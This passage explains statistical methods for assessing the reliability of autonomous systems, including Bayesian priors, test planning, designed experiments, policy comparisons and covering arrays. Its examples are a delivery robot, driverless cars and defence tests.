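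Each of these grounds has a weakness. A watchdog may work exactly as specified and still miss hazards particular to this robot, so nobody can measure its effectiveness separately from the robot. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a guidance document that excludes reliability predictions based on development records, because the available methods gave results that did not merit confidence. Thorough assessments also go wrong, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples.

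If the belief is wrong, the shorter test gives the town much less protection. A robot exactly at the limit would complete 8,300 crossings without a collision about 44% of the time, but it would pass the zero-failure test only 5% of the time. Suppose makers who claim 90% confidence are right only half the time. Then 8,300 crossings without a collision justify as little as 68% confidence, although the makers will report 95%.

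In a talk, Strigini (2025) showed that a modest doubt about a strict safety claim can account for nearly all of the estimated risk. If an assessor is 90% sure that a system has a mishap in one mission in ten million, but thinks the rate could otherwise be one in 100, the overall chance of a mishap is about one in 1,000 per mission. He recommends looking for a backup claim in the existing safety analysis. If the same assessor can show that the rate is no worse than one in 10,000 even when the main claim is false, the overall chance falls to about one in 100,000. For the robot's makers, this may be a better use of effort than trying to raise 90% to 95%.

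### Driverless cars

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem of showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. They assumed an engineering goal of one-hundredth of the human death rate. With 90% prior confidence that the cars meet this goal, the required distance without a death falls from 275 million miles to 69 million, and with 10% it rises to 476 million.

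Deaths during the test greatly increase the mileage required. To show a rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths, the conservative method with 90% prior confidence requires about 79 billion miles, against 6.4 billion with a uniform prior. For a stricter claim after a single death, the figures are 3.9 billion and 1.15 billion. So the method saves miles only if a company's cars kill nobody during the test and regulators accept a strong claim about the cars beforehand. The method looks more useful for machines with looser requirements. Zhao and colleagues give the example of farm or industrial vehicles that must fail no more than once in 1,000 miles, where a strong prior belief brings the test below 1,000 miles.

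### What survives a software update

After an update, the cautious approach is to restart the count of test results. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) counts results towards a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. With weekly updates, the robot's team would never have more than one week's crossings to count.

Zhao and colleagues let old results count in part. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, and again uses the worst prior consistent with everything stated. Below, each machine's old version has a record just long enough for 95% confidence, about 8,300 crossings for the robot and 69 million miles for the cars. The robot's figures come from applying the same formula to the town's limit.

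| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Extra clean crossings, robot | Extra miles without a death, cars |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | none |
| 99% | about 2,400 | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 21,900 | about 170 million |

A 1% doubt that the new version is no worse than the old one adds about five weeks of testing for the robot's team, at 500 crossings a week. With a 20% doubt, the new version needs more testing than the old one did. The team can ignore the old record and start afresh with 8,300 crossings if it is willing to say that it is 90% confident that the new version's own failure rate is below one in 100,000. The 21,900 crossings apply if it can say only that the new version is probably no worse than one it trusted.

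A very long record for the old version can even increase the testing that the new one needs. Zhao and colleagues explain that this happens because the assessor has not ruled out the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the update made it worse. Each mile the old version drives without a failure is slightly more likely under that possibility than if both versions are merely good, so over enough miles the assessor's small doubt about the update grows.

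In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn that using beliefs about an old system as the prior for its replacement gives results that are too optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is at least as good. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the old robot had a fault that causes a collision in one crossing in ten. With that prior, 500 clean crossings practically rule the fault out. But the update may have only reduced the fault to one collision in 1,000 crossings, in which case the improved robot would still have a 61% chance of completing 500 crossings without a collision.

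A team also cannot rely on a steady trend of improvement. The latest update is the one about to go into service, but a model fitted to past versions does not reflect that update's effect until the next failure occurs.

### Expanding service in stages

An assessor can also evaluate a more limited claim. The town may not need to know the robot's long-run collision rate, only whether it is likely to avoid collisions for the next few months. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument for aircraft. The Airbus A320 family had by then made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might number 1,000. Those tests cannot support a claim about tens of millions of flights, but together with good evidence from development, they may support a claim about a small fleet's first six months. Six months without an accident then support a claim about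 a longer period with more aircraft.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) develops this into a method for deciding how fast a fleet of driverless vehicles may grow. Suppose the robot's makers are 90% confident that it has no fault that could ever cause a collision, and assume nothing about its failure rate if it does have one. After 500 clean crossings, the chance that the next 500 are also clean is at least 97.4%, whatever that failure rate is, compared with about 50% under the uniform prior. The guarantee depends only on the ratio of future to past crossings, so after 1,000 clean crossings it covers the next 1,000. The town could therefore keep doubling the total after each clean stage, with at most a 2.6% risk of a collision in the next stage.

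As a fleet grows, it uses up its permitted crossings sooner, so the assured period lengthens more slowly in calendar time than it would for a fleet of constant size. The robot and its surroundings also have to stay the same, or at least get no worse. This is easier to arrange for a truck in an open-cast mine than for cars sold to millions of people.

### Test plans with two risks

Makers also want to know how likely their system is to fail the test. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents test plans that weigh the interests of both consumers and makers. The *consumer's risk* is the probability that a system is unacceptable given that it passed, and the *producer's risk* is the probability that it is good given that it failed. The paper also calculates the chance of passing and the length of the test.

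Their prior came from two years of disengagements reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, mainly by Waymo. They treated 0.016 disengagements per vehicle per day as unacceptable and 0.013 as good, with each car driving 210 miles a day. They compared plans that limited the consumer's risk to at most 8.6%. A plan that allowed no disengagements had a producer's risk of about 31% and only about a 25% chance of a pass. Allowing 50 disengagements cut the producer's risk below 2% and raised the chance of passing above 90%, but took 2,833 vehicle-days. For a maker willing to accept a producer's risk of up to 10%, the best plan took 1,302 vehicle-days and allowed 21 disengagements, with a 76% chance of passing.

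These risks differ from those in ordinary test planning, where the consumer's risk is the chance that an unacceptable system passes. A car exactly at the unacceptable rate would average about 21 disengagements in 1,302 vehicle-days, so it would pass this test about 57% of the time. Zheng and colleagues get 8.6% largely because the earlier data had already made such a poor rate unlikely. The plan therefore suits a system that has barely changed since those data were collected, but it would be a weak test of a heavily updated one.

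### Does the answer restate the prior?

A sceptic can say the same of every Bayesian method described here, that it gives the assessor's own belief back in a more impressive form. The robot's real budget gives this objection good support, because 500 clean crossings would raise the makers' confidence only from 90% to 90.4%. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) contains a similar example, for a vehicle that moves to a setting with fewer adverse situations. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, the confidence was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raised it to 89.9%, and more of them would hardly have helped, because the assessor's stated beliefs limited how high the confidence could go.

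Zhao and colleagues reply that their method removes unstated assumptions. The remaining belief can be stated in one sentence, and a regulator can ask what supports it, reject it, or repeat the calculation with 50% in place of 90%. Engineers can then see the gap between the claim and the evidence, and what further verification to do. Zhao and colleagues seem right about hidden assumptions, but the remaining belief is still not evidence. The makers and the town can reasonably disagree about a number that moves the requirement from 8,300 crossings to 32,700. The town would do well to settle that number, and the grounds for it, before the first crossing.

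### Proving part of the answer

A proof can shorten a test without relying on belief. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines proofs about some of a program's inputs with random sampling of the rest. Its example is a small safety monitor that receives a whole number, usually a low one. An automatic solver proves in one step that the monitor always gives the safe answer for inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of real use. For the remaining 0.57%, the outcome depends on arithmetic that the solver cannot resolve, so the method runs the monitor on random inputs from that region alone. Each of these runs is about 175 times as informative as a run on an input drawn from ordinary use.

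The total uncertainty has two parts: the share of real use that neither proof nor sampling has yet covered, and the statistical error in the sampled regions. At each step, the algorithm does whatever reduces the total most for the effort required, and it stops when the total is small enough. The stated confidence holds whenever the algorithm stops, whereas it can fail to hold when a team extends its test after a bad result. On programs whose rare failures lie in a few regions, Ray and Thakkar found that the algorithm needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling.

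The same reasoning would greatly reduce the testing the robot needs. Suppose engineers could prove that it never collides when no vehicle is within 100 metres, and that 99% of its crossings are like this. The other 1%, the crossings in traffic, could then have a collision rate of one in 100 without breaking the town's limit. The team could show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher by running 299 of these crossings without a collision, which is a feasible number. But if crossings in traffic make up 3% of the total, the same test supports only a limit of three collisions in 10,000 crossings overall. The proof would also have to cover the cameras and the neural network that detects vehicles. Ray and Thakkar's tool handles only programs with whole-number inputs, a known frequency for each input and fairly simple arithmetic, so it could work for a watchdog but is far from able to handle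 a whole robot.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews a wide range of proposals for reducing test mileage. Its baseline is the standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. The standard's worked example is automatic emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end collision by braking for no reason. The tester divides the distance people drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, adjusts the result with safety factors, and derives the mileage needed to show that false braking is no more frequent. Every other hazardous behaviour needs its own calculation.

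The reviewers asked whether each proposal's saving could be quantified, what threatened its validity, which steps in its argument were missing, and whether it worked without access to the system's internals. Lack of access is a practical obstacle to proofs, since a carmaker that buys software from a supplier may not have the source code. Several proposals looked promising, but all had missing steps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace road testing. At higher levels of automation, however, the same derivation leads to infeasible road-testing distances. A draft international specification nevertheless suggests that cars that drive themselves under limited conditions need about as much test driving as today's driver-assistance systems.

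## Designed experiments: how performance varies with conditions

Five hundred crossings can show a good deal about which conditions make the delivery robot perform worse, even though they cannot show that it meets the town's limit on collisions. To identify those conditions, the team needs a *designed experiment*, a set of trials in which the tester chooses the factor settings together so that the results separate the effect of each factor. If the team made all its wet crossings at night and the robot did badly in them, no later analysis could separate the effect of rain from that of darkness.

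### Choosing the response, factors and levels

Planning starts with the question the experiment has to answer. In the training course in *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013), from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, planners then choose the responses to measure, the factors and their levels, and finally the design. The robot's team wants to know which of its five conditions reduce performance, and by how much. It counts a crossing as a success if the robot reaches the far kerb within a minute without forcing a driver to brake hard, and it also records the miss distance.

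For every other condition that might matter, the team must decide whether to vary it, hold it constant, or let it vary and record it. For example, the team might use the same five-kilogram parcel on every crossing and record the temperature. Air Force operational testers make this choice with a table. If one level of a factor dominates real use, they usually fix the factor at that level and run only a few demonstrations at the others. That makes sense for measuring typical performance, but it seems risky for an autonomous system, whose worst failures may come from the unusual level.

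Testing each factor at two levels keeps an experiment small, but shows only how performance differs between the ends of the range. A robot that handled traffic at 30 and 50 km/h but not at 40 would appear to have no trouble with speed. Adding a third level at 40 km/h would reveal the failure, but would require testing more combinations.

### From 32 combinations to 16

Changing one factor at a time from an easy baseline (day, dry, slow traffic, two lanes, no pedestrians) gives six combinations, each with about 83 of the team's crossings. The team would estimate the effect of rain by comparing about 83 crossings in rain with 83 at the baseline, and would never test rain at night.

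A *full factorial* design includes every combination of levels, so five factors with two levels each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Every crossing helps estimate the effect of every factor. The *main effect* of rain is the difference between the average response in the wet crossings and the average in the dry ones. The other four factors balance out because each of their levels occurs equally often in both groups. The design also measures *interactions*, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. For example, rain may do little harm by day but a lot at night.

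The team can halve the number of combinations and lose very little. A *fractional factorial* design is a chosen part of the full set. In the half fraction below, the team runs only the combinations in which an even number of factors are at their second level (night, rain, 50 km/h, four lanes, several pedestrians). The cells show whether pedestrians are crossing:

| | 30 km/h, two lanes | 30 km/h, four lanes | 50 km/h, two lanes | 50 km/h, four lanes |
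|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | None | Several | Several | None |
| Day, raining | Several | None | None | Several |
| Night, dry | Several | None | None | Several |
| Night, raining | None | Several | Several | None |

Running each of these 16 combinations 31 times takes 496 crossings. Each factor is at each of its two levels in eight combinations, so for every factor the team compares 248 crossings at one level with 248 at the other.

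The team gives up the ability to separate certain effects, a problem statisticians call *aliasing*. In the half fraction, the levels of any four factors determine the level of the fifth. The main effect of pedestrians therefore has the same estimate as the interaction among the other four factors, and each two-factor interaction has the same estimate as the interaction among the remaining three. Testers generally accept this because interactions among three or more factors tend to be small, though that is less certain with a learned component. The half fraction still includes every combination of levels for any four factors, so if the robot failed only at night, in rain and in fast traffic, 62 of the crossings would expose this failure. Covering arrays achieve that kind of coverage with fewer tests but do not give balanced estimates of effects.

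Cutting the number of combinations further is riskier. With eight, the team might use four-lane roads only for crossings that are either dry and by day or wet and at night. Suppose road width makes no difference and the robot succeeds 95% of the time, except on wet nights, when it succeeds 85% of the time. All the wet-night crossings are on four-lane roads, so the success rate there averages 90%, compared with 95% on two-lane roads. A robot that never failed in the easiest conditions and lost five percentage points each to night, rain and four-lane roads would produce the same averages, so the team couldn't tell the two robots apart using these eight combinations.

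### Random order, blocks and repeats

DOT&E warns against firing all the short-range shots first and the long-range shots last. The crew improves with practice, so long-range shots would look easier than they are. Running the trials in random order prevents such a trend from coinciding with changes in any one factor. For the robot, the trend might come from a lens getting dirtier over the weeks.

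Randomisation turns these nuisances into scatter, and *blocking* removes some of the scatter. If the team had a sprinkler to make rain on demand, it could run all 16 combinations in random order within each 24 hours and repeat this on 31 days, with each day as a block. Unusually aggressive drivers on one day would affect both levels of every factor, so their effect would largely cancel out of the comparisons. The 31 repeats of each combination would let the team measure the remaining scatter.

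### What 496 crossings can detect

Before testing, the team should work out the power for each factor. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the success rates at a factor's two levels and *p̄* their average. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, the number of crossings needed at each level is about

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The team needs about 140 crossings per level to detect a fall in success from 95% to 85% with 80% power. The half fraction provides 248 per level, which raises the power to 96%. Changing one factor at a time would provide only 83 per level, for a power of about 58%. The smallest fall from 95% that the half fraction can detect with 80% power is a fall to 88%.

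The same formula shows that this budget is far too small for studying rare failures. To distinguish one collision per 1,000 crossings from two, the team would need about 23,500 crossings per level, 95 times what it has. With 248 crossings at each rate, there is a 47% chance of seeing no collisions at all. Balancing the factors lets each crossing count towards every comparison, but it does not increase the number of failures observed.

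Interactions are harder to detect than main effects of the same apparent size. Suppose the success rate falls from 95% to 85% only on wet nights. The effect of rain, averaged over day and night, is then five points, and the contrast that measures the interaction is also five points. The team has a little under a 60% chance of detecting either one.

The experiment also tests 15 effects, five main effects and ten interactions between pairs of factors. If none were real and each test had a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 54%. Dividing the 5% among the 15 tests keeps that chance to at most 5%, but reduces the chance of detecting the ten-point fall from 96% to about 78%.

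Power can differ between factors within one experiment. In a DOT&E example, testers planned 32 runs of a ship's computer network, with two levels of network load, two types of transmission and four security classifications. The power to detect an effect of one standard deviation of the run-to-run scatter was 93% for load and transmission but only 60% for classification, whose four levels each had fewer runs. These figures appear to be based on a 20% risk of a false alarm for each factor, which is much higher than the usual 5%.

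### What a continuous response gains

Recording miss distances can greatly reduce the number of crossings the team needs. Suppose a crossing succeeds whenever the miss distance exceeds some safe gap, and miss distances follow a bell curve with the same spread in all conditions. A fall in success from 95% to 85% means the average miss distance has shifted by about 0.6 standard deviations. The team can detect that shift with about 43 crossings per level, compared with 140 if it records only success or failure. If the standard deviation is one metre, the team can detect a shift of 25 centimetres with all 248 crossings per level.

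DOT&E reports similar savings for a search aircraft that has to find a target within about six hours. Testers can record whether it found the target, or how long it took. The total runs needed to detect the effect of a factor, with 90% confidence and 80% power, were:

| Difference in the chance of detection | Recording only whether it found the target | Recording the time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percentage points | 44 | 24 |
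| 30 | 74 | 38 |
| 20 | 166 | 98 |

Some runs end before the aircraft finds anything, so they have no detection time. The analyst treats these results as *censored*, meaning the time is known only to exceed some value, such as 6.1 hours, and fits a distribution to the exact and censored times together. The fitted curve gives the probability of detection within six hours, so the analyst can still check the original requirement. In an example with 16 runs, four in each combination of two locations and two target speeds, the yes-or-no data could not show which factor mattered. The detection times showed that the aircraft did poorly against slow targets at one location and met its threshold in the other three combinations.

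The saving depends on the fitted distribution having roughly the right shape. For the robot, a shift in average miss distance is also, by itself, weak evidence about collisions, because they come from the extreme end of the distribution. Extrapolating to that end is a separate problem.

Sometimes pass or fail is the only practical response. *Dealing with Categorical Data Part 2 of 3*, a guide for testers, covers three ways to size an experiment in that case. One uses the arcsine transformation, which replaces a success rate *p* with 2 arcsin √*p* so that the scatter is about the same at every rate. This method gives 132 crossings per level for the robot's ten-point fall, close to the 140 above. The other two are a signal-to-noise calculation and inverse binomial sampling, in which the tester continues until a set number of events has occurred.

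### Factors that are hard to change

The team may have no sprinkler, so it has to test in whatever weather occurs. Suppose it makes its 496 crossings in 16 sessions of 31, eight wet and eight dry, and varies the other factors within each session. This is a *split-plot* design. The name comes from farming, where an experimenter might have to irrigate a whole field at once but could sow a different variety in each strip.

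The comparison between wet and dry now depends mainly on the number of sessions. If results within a session have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for clustered trials shows that the 248 wet crossings provide only as much information as about 62 independent ones, and the chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 85% drops below one half. If an analyst ignores the sessions, the risk of finding an effect of rain that doesn't exist rises from the nominal 5% to about 33%. Factors that change within sessions are affected much less, because both of their levels share the same day's conditions.

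A jammer test in the DOT&E appendices shows how much statistical power can differ between factors in the same experiment. The testers had eight sorties. During a flight, they could turn the jamming on and off but could not change the type of aircraft. They had a 97.5% chance of detecting a one-standard-deviation effect of jamming, but only a 26% chance of detecting an effect of that size for aircraft type. Improving the aircraft comparison would have required more sorties, because more passes within each sortie would have helped little.

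The aircraft in that test also could not fly some combinations, so no standard table of runs would fit. The testers used an *optimal design*, in which a computer searches the permitted combinations for the set that gives the most precise estimates under a chosen model. If each row of a matrix *X* holds the factor settings of one run, along with any products that represent interactions, a *D-optimal* design maximises the determinant of *X*ᵀ*X*. For ordinary linear models, this minimises the joint uncertainty about all the effects. The robot's half fraction is already D-optimal for a model with main effects and interactions between pairs. If the police forbade crossings with pedestrians on fast roads at night, the team could use a computer to find the best design without those crossings.

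An optimal design is optimal only for the model that the tester chose. If the model assumes that success changes steadily with traffic speed, the computer puts the runs at the lowest and highest speeds, and the tester cannot tell from the data whether the assumption is wrong.

### Fitting a model to the results

For pass-or-fail responses, analysts usually fit a *logistic regression*. If *p* is the probability of success, the model is

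ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + β₁₂*x*₁*x*₂ + …

where each *x* codes the level of a factor, each β is the size of an effect, and the product terms are interactions. The quantity on the left is the *log-odds*, which can take any value, so the fitted probability always stays between 0 and 1. A fall from 95% to 85% is a fall of 1.21 in the log-odds. All the trials contribute to each estimate, so the results are more precise than separate averages for each combination. In a DOT&E illustration, fitting one model made the confidence intervals 25% to 50% narrower.

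Laura Freeman, a statistician at the Institute for Defense Analyses, used logistic regression to analyze 392 firings of Excalibur, a guided artillery shell that had to succeed 80% of the time. Propellant charge and temperature both clearly affected the success rate, which was 83% at ambient temperature, 78% in heat and 64% in cold. The 19-point difference between ambient and cold was statistically significant, but the five-point difference between ambient and hot could easily have been due to chance. Failures were also more common with larger charges, although the two largest charges did not differ.

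The firings came from several phases of testing, and nobody assigned charges and temperatures at random. If the testers fired more of the early, less mature shells in the cold, the shells' age could explain part of the 19 points. Freeman's analysis includes a similar warning. The patterns in the model are worth investigating, but these 392 firings cannot establish what caused them. A smaller randomised experiment might.

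Another DOT&E example compares a new air-to-ground missile with an old one in 16 shots, one for each combination of missile, range, altitude and airspeed, with two levels of each factor. The average miss distance was between 9 and 11 in three of the four combinations of range and airspeed, and 41 at long range and high speed. Testers who changed one factor at a time from short range and low speed would have found nothing wrong. The two missiles did not differ detectably, but the data are consistent with the new missile's average miss distance being anywhere from about 10 shorter to about 7 longer than the old one's.

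A fitted model can also correct for the mix of conditions. When the US Navy tested a submarine's mine-detecting sonar for a second time, the average detection rate appeared to have fallen. DOT&E's breakdown by type of mine showed no significant change in the sonar's performance; the average was lower because the second minefield had a different mix of mines. The robot's raw average also depends on the mix of conditions. If it succeeds in 95% of dry crossings and 85% of wet ones, its average in the half fraction is 90%, because half of those crossings are wet. In a town where one crossing in ten is wet, the expected success rate is 94%.

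### Responses that change abruptly

Two-level designs work best when performance changes gradually between the levels. If a system copes well up to some point and then fails, the tester may want to locate that point. A tutorial from the Institute for Defense Analyses (2016) covers *sensitivity experiments*, which armour testers use to relate a projectile's speed to its chance of penetration. In the simplest kind, the tester lowers the speed after each penetration and raises it after each shot the armour stops, so most shots end up near the speed where the outcome is uncertain. The robot's team could use the same method to look for the traffic speed at which the robot starts to misjudge gaps.

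If the team doesn't know where performance changes, it can use a *space-filling* design, which spreads the runs over the whole range of conditions. A common kind is the *Latin hypercube*. For 20 runs, the team divides the range of each factor into 20 bands and places exactly one run in each band of every factor. A factor such as the height of the sun then takes 20 different values instead of two. This is easy in simulation, where every setting takes the same effort, but hard on a real street.

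Such data suit a *Gaussian process*, a model that estimates the response at a new setting from the responses at nearby ones. The analyst first chooses how quickly similarity fades with distance, often by the formula

exp(−*d*² / 2ℓ²)

where *d* is the distance between two settings and ℓ is the *length scale*, usually estimated from the data. With a length scale of 10 degrees of sun height, responses three degrees apart have a correlation of 0.96, and responses 30 degrees apart have almost none. Let *K* hold the correlations among the runs, *k* their correlations with the new setting, *y* the observed responses measured from their average, and τ² the variance of the scatter relative to that of the underlying response. The predicted departure from the average is then *k*ᵀ(*K* + τ²*I*)⁻¹*y*, where *I* is the identity matrix. The model can follow curves of almost any shape, and it also gives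 an uncertainty that grows with distance from the runs.

That uncertainty can be badly misleading when the response jumps. Suppose glare blinds the robot's camera only when the sun is between four and six degrees above the horizon. Twenty runs, one in each three-degree band of sun height from 0 to 60 degrees, have at most a two in three chance of including one in the glare. If the failure also requires a pedestrian to approach from one tenth of the possible directions, the chance of seeing it is about 7%. When every run misses the glare, the model predicts good performance there with high confidence because it has runs close by on both sides. Once the analyst has fixed the length scale, the stated uncertainty depends on where the runs were and how noisy they are, not on whether the response is actually smooth.

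If a run does land in the glare, the model may treat the failure as scatter, or it may fit a shorter length scale, which makes its predictions less certain at every other sun height too. Analysts can fit separate models to separate regions, which handles jumps better, but they need enough runs on both sides of a jump to detect it.

### Experiments on classifiers

Designed experiments are much cheaper when the system under test is a program. Hong and colleagues describe one that Lian and colleagues ran to find out how much an uneven mix of classes in the training data would reduce the performance of two types of classifier, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and a convolutional neural network. The classifiers sorted pairs of genes into three classes of relationship.

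The three classes' shares of the training data must add up to one, so raising one share lowers at least one other. The researchers therefore used a *mixture design* with seven mixes. In three mixes, one class made up 98% of the data. Another three split the data almost equally between two classes, and the last gave each class a third. The researchers tested both classifiers with each mix on two datasets, for a total of 28 combinations, and ran each combination twice. The response was the average *AUC*. The AUC for a class is the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of that class above a random non-member.

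On test data with equal numbers of each class, balanced training data generally gave better results, and XGBoost outperformed the neural network on both datasets. But on one dataset, both classifiers did best when the third class made up more than an equal share of the training data. Comparing only "balanced" with "unbalanced" data would not have revealed this. We can be less sure that the ranking of the classifiers holds generally, because both datasets involve the same biological task.

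### Comparing robot policies

Robot researchers face a problem closer to the delivery robot's, since a person has to reset the scene after every trial. They often compare two *policies*, the trained programs that turn camera images into movements, using 10 to 60 trials of each. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that researchers are tempted to add trials and rerun the same test when the first batch is inconclusive. If they test ten times at evenly spaced intervals, a nominal 5% risk of a false alarm rises to about 19%.

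The method, called STEP, belongs to the same family as Wald's sequential test. The researcher chooses the largest number of trials the team can run and a total risk of error, such as 5%, which the method spreads evenly over the trials. Before testing starts, a computer works out which pairs of success counts would justify stopping after each trial, while keeping the total risk within the chosen limit for any two equally good policies.

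In tests on real robots, the number of trials needed depended heavily on the size of the difference:

| Comparison | Success rates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping a spill, unfamiliar or familiar objects | 28% and 80% | Settled after 7 to 14 trials each |
| Folding a towel, briefly or fully trained policy | 56% and 92% | Settled after 17 to 23 trials each |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, more or less clutter | 59% and 68% | Undecided after 100 each |
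| Putting a carrot on a plate, two different policies | 68% and 76% | Undecided after 100 each |

The ranges cover STEP and two older sequential methods. Snyder and colleagues estimate that the undecided comparisons would have needed a budget of about 500 trials per policy, ten times the usual number in the field. The power formula gives a similar number, about 450, for the comparison between 59% and 68%. Many published improvements of less than ten percentage points probably rest on too few trials to distinguish them from chance. The quick results are also limited, because the towel trials used five starting positions ten times each and so are better evidence about those positions than about folding towels in general.

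*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which the Toyota Research Institute tested whether a robot learns a task better if it first trains on many others. The researchers trained a general model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, adapted it to individual tasks, and compared it with policies trained from scratch on a single task. They ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation, with 50 real or 200 simulated trials for nearly every combination of task, policy and condition.

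The real trials followed Fisher's principles closely. In each block, the robot ran every policy in random order from the same starting arrangement of objects. Between runs, the operator matched the scene to an image overlaid on the camera view. The operators did not know which policy was running, so their expectations could not affect when they stopped a trial or how they scored it. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 recorded runs and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of them. That error rate is tolerable for comparing success rates near 50%, but it would be far too high for measuring a failure rate of one in 1,000.

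The researchers also scored how many steps of a task the robot completed. Across five long tasks, such as coring and slicing an apple, the success rates separated the two kinds of policy on only two, while the step scores separated them on four.

Overall, the adapted policies did better than those trained from scratch. In simulation, they were significantly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under ordinary conditions, and on 10 of the 16 when the researchers changed the lighting, colours and camera positions. This looks like an interaction in which broad training helps most when conditions differ from the training data. Counting significant results is a rough way to measure an interaction, but the gap in the combined success rates also widened.

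One task, turning a cup upside down, showed the opposite pattern. Under ordinary conditions, the adapted policy succeeded only 33.5% of the time, and in 89 of 200 trials the robot never moved from its starting position. This freezing disappeared under the changed conditions, which should have been harder. A model with only separate effects for the policy and the conditions would not have predicted this.

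The researchers corrected for comparing several policies on a task, but not for looking at many tasks. Over 16 tasks, the chance of at least one false difference could be as high as 56%, so the combined results deserve more trust than a narrow win on any single task. The researchers also note that their uncertainty estimates leave out the randomness of training, which in split-plot terms is the hardest factor to change. Two hundred trials of one trained policy measure that policy well, but a second training run on the same data might produce a policy that never freezes over the cup, or one that freezes somewhere else.

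## Tests chosen to find failures: combination coverage and adaptive search

A designed experiment repeats each combination of conditions so that a team can measure how much each factor matters. Testers who mainly want to find failures can instead try as many combinations as possible with few repeats, or use each result to choose the next test.

### Covering arrays

The delivery robot's engineers might add five factors to their list: parked cars, kerb height, slope, parcel weight and phone signal. With two levels each, the ten factors have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, about twice as many as the team has crossings. But six crossings are enough to try every pair of levels, such as night with rain or a steep slope with a heavy parcel:

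| Test | Light | Rain | Speed | Width | Pedestrians | Parked cars | Kerb | Slope | Parcel | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

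A 0 stands for the easier level of each factor (day, dry, slow traffic and so on) and a 1 for the harder one. The table is a *covering array*, a small set of tests in which every combination of levels of any *t* factors occurs at least once. Here *t*, called the array's *strength*, is two.

The recipe comes from *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011). The first row is all 0s, so any two columns are both 0 there. Each column has three 1s in the remaining five rows, in a different set of three rows for each column. Any two sets of three rows out of five overlap, so both columns have a 1 in some row. Because the sets differ, each column also has a 1 where the other has a 0. There are ten ways to choose three rows from five, so the recipe produces ten columns.

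The number of tests grows slowly as factors are added. By the same recipe, ten tests cover every pair among 126 two-level factors. Greater strength requires more tests. For ten two-level factors, the smallest possible array has 12 tests for all triples and 24 for all combinations of four. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an array of 13 tests for the triples, one more than the minimum. Extra levels also add tests. With four levels for each of ten factors, an array for triples has 151 tests, while covering the same combinations with purely random tests would take more than 900.

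A covering array reduces the number of tests, but Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* that it can expose a failure without identifying its cause. If the robot fails only test 2, for example, the cause could be any of the 15 pairs of levels, out of that test's 45, that occur in no other test. The team would have to run more crossings to find out which.

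### How many conditions it takes to cause a failure

Covering pairs or triples is worthwhile only if most failures depend on few factors. NIST researchers began investigating this in 1999, using records of real software failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system that stores scientific data. They compared these with recalls of medical devices and with bug reports for the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. The 2010 guide adds a study of network security software. The table gives the percentage of failures that a tester could trigger by setting no more than the stated number of conditions:

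| Conditions | Medical devices | Browser | Web server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Testing only pairs of conditions would have missed 30% of the server failures and 38% of the network security failures, but no recorded failure needed more than six conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page last updated in 2024, therefore describes tests of all combinations of four to six factors as "effectively exhaustive", although it says they cannot guarantee finding every defect.

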